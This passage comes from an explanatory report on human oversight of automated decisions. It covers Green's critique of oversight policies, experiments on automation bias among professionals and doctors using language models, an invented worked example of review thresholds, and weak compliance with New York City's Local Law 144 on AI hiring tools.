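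This comparison leaves out some of the harm. The other 700 have no good defence, and they may lose a reasonable settlement if software encourages them to fight. Their opponents and the courts also pay for hopeless filings, as Nippon claims to have done. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Some users would also have found help without the software. Robert (2026) reports in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that more clients now consult AI before they hire a lawyer, and some of them may already have sent a damaging letter by then.

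A ban on personal advice by software would prevent these harms, but it would also leave the 210 without the software's help. The Texas rule lets the software help them, but doesn't require anyone to check whether its advice is good. Requiring every company that offers help with a particular legal problem to carry out a test like the one in the DoNotPay order, whatever the company advertises, would address more of the risk. Such a test would be practical for a debt-answer form with a limited set of defences, but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot that people can ask about anything.

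People would still have to take the cases the software can't handle. The New York State Bar Association's *Approved Report and Recommendations on AI and Access to Justice in 2025* (2025) recommends that legal services organisations start with low-risk internal uses before they offer tools to clients. This cautious approach could free some staff time for those cases. New York already exempts law students in approved programmes run by lawyers, and such a programme could answer the questions that a debt chatbot refers to it. Supervised students with two semesters of training would not fully replace attorneys, but their help would be free.

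## Evidence on whether human reviewers correct machines

Most laws on automated decisions assume that a competent person with enough authority and information will catch the software's mistakes. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The results are mixed, but people perform worse than most of the legal definitions assume.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

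*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 documents, which Green found by searching for recent legislation and reading academic work, news stories and software vendors' manuals. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

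Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. The underlying problem is that agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors.

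The second flaw is that a human reviewer makes bad software look safe and takes the blame when the software fails. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may not change any sentence.

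Under Green's two-stage alternative, an agency would first have to justify the software in writing, explaining whether the decision needs individual discretion and whether the software is reliable enough. If people are to oversee the software, the agency would also need experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, showing that they can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar requirement that its city council approve surveillance technology before it is used.

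This puts the burden of proof on the agency that chose the software instead of on the caseworker. None of the policies Green surveyed required such experiments in advance.

### How far the criticism goes

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers do correct machines. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make judgements in which they had no stake. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field.

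A professional may therefore do better than these experiments suggest. This weakens one part of Green's proposal, because an agency that tests laypeople first might abandon an arrangement that would have worked with its own staff. But experts may do better in an experiment than at work, because they know someone is watching them and they don't have a large caseload to finish by a deadline.

There are also reasons besides accuracy to have a reviewer. The European Commission's first argument for the 1995 directive was that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them. A hearing can serve that purpose even if it rarely changes the result, as long as the reviewer reads what the person wrote.

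### Lenders and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending, two of the decisions that most concern legislators. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

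The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

A third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had and showed them how it graded each characteristic.

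The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when either AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares their results with what they would have achieved by always following the advice:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI, actual choices | Generic AI, if always followed |
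|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The last column may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers tested it on the same applicants they used to train it. But the professionals chose no better than chance, with or without the AI.

The discriminatory advice still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men, while the generic AI increased the bias against Italians. The two publications differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. The conference paper reports that the bias reversed and women were discriminated against, while one passage of the full report describes only a smaller bias against men, with a reversal among male professionals.

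Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. This is a problem for any law that depends on reviewers to report how much a score mattered, as Colorado's interim draft rules do. In interviews with 13 of the participants, Gaudeul and colleagues also found that people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would at least replace their impression of their work with a record of it.

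### Advice that confirms a hunch

Many people show automation bias in some cases and ignore good advice in others, depending on what they already think. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed those that matched their own professional intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust.

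Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They found none, since people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But members of the public were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which the researchers call selective adherence.

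They did not find the same pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

Selective adherence is hard to regulate because the legal tests of authority, training and access to the file would not detect it. A reviewer who rejects half of the software's recommendations looks independent, but may be accepting the errors that match their prejudices.

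### Doctors and language models

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained in AI catch a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained errors that the researchers had inserted.

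Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

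In the trial, bad AI advice lowered the doctors' scores despite training and 12.5 minutes per case. An untrained group might have done even worse. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. They used ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

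This is encouraging, but it isn't clear that the doctors became more critical. They may have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. That still helps patients when the light is right, but if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and doctors will have less reason to look further.

### What seems to help

Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, and cites experiments in which this improved results. Standard 1 of Colorado's August draft would have rewarded this method. It takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the case without help.

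Explanations help reviewers correct machines less than their place in the law suggests. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which seeing how a model worked made its errors harder to detect. Legislators still have good reasons to require explanations, since nobody can check or contest an unexplained number. But an explanation does not necessarily help a reviewer understand the case better.

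The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, a rule Green lists as a safeguard worth testing. If agreeing takes one click, that rule probably discourages corrections. An agency could avoid this by requiring a short reason for agreement as well.

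More time should help reviewers who have only seconds to decide, as Cigna's doctors did under PxDx, but the Pakistani trial suggests that time alone is not enough. Training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to Green. There is less evidence on accountability, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. Accountability can also backfire if reviewers are blamed only for overriding the machine, because agreeing with it is then the safest choice.

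### Choosing a handover threshold

An organisation can also send reviewers only the cases where the software is least certain. Suppose the invented lender's software decides 1,000 applications and gets 60 wrong, with 20 errors in the 100 least certain cases, 20 in the next 200 and 20 in the remaining 700. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case, corrects 60% of the wrong decisions they see and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. All these figures are invented.

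| Cases sent to the reviewer | Hours of work | Software errors left | New errors by the reviewer | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 least certain | 25 | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| 300 least certain | 75 | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| All 1,000 | 250 | 24 | 47 | 71 |

The first 25 hours of review prevent eight wrong decisions, and the next 50 hours prevent only three more. Reviewing everything leaves the fewest software errors uncorrected but produces the most wrong decisions overall, because 680 of the last 700 cases were decided correctly and the reviewer wrongly changes 34 of them. Handing cases to this reviewer reduces errors only where the software is wrong more than about 8% of the time.

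The result changes with a better reviewer, who corrects 80% of errors and wrongly reverses only 2% of the right decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 cases then leaves about 31 wrong decisions, but reviewing only 300 leaves about 33. The lender would spend another 175 hours to prevent about two mistakes.

A wrong refusal and a wrong approval count equally in the table, but they harm different people. If the lender considers wrong refusals worse, it could send refusals to human reviewers at a lower level of doubt than approvals.

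A threshold works only if the software reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Software that has confused two people with the same name may report full confidence in a decision about the wrong person. The reviewer never sees the 20 errors among the 700 confident decisions at the two intermediate thresholds, so the lender also needs to review a random sample of those decisions, like the sample German tax law requires. The unreviewed decisions would still count as solely automated, even with a sensible threshold.

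### What a reversal rate can show

Regulators and courts often want to know how frequently reviewers disagree with the software, but judging reviewers by that rate alone can favor the weaker one. In the threshold example, the weaker reviewer reverses 83 of the 1,000 decisions (8.3%), 47 of them wrongly, while the better reviewer reverses about 67 (6.7%).

The lenders and recruiters in the European experiment often disagreed with the AI but gained nothing by doing so. Some guidance treats routine agreement as a sign of token review. Green argues that if software needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

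Reversal rates are more useful as a reason to investigate. A rate near zero together with an average review time of a few seconds is good evidence that nobody is reading the files. If one reviewer reverses 10% of similar cases and a colleague reverses 1%, at least one of them probably needs help. A sudden rise in reversals after a software update may indicate a new fault. Green also suggests tracking overrides by race, which could reveal reviewers who give the benefit of the doubt to people of some races and not others.

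To find out whether a reviewer's reversals are correct, someone has to recheck random samples of both the reversed decisions and the unchanged ones, without knowing what the software or the reviewer decided.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some evidence of how organisations respond when the role humans play in a decision determines whether the organisation has legal duties, which experiments cannot show. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

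New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters give the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% can therefore say that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to dispute this.

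In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% use applicant-tracking software.

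The gap does not prove that the other companies broke the law. Some applicant-tracking software only stores applications, and some employers may give more weight to human judgement. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring its duties. The ICO's findings in Britain suggest that other employers may wrongly believe that their recruiters make the decisions.

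The published audits also don't show whether recruiters later corrected the software's bias or added their own. They compare how often the software selects people from different groups or gives them high scores. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, and Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data could hide larger differences.

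Enforcement was also weak. According to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

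The agency has agreed to improve its handling of complaints and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations could show how recruiters use a score, which a published audit can't. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency to be more aggressive generally under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.
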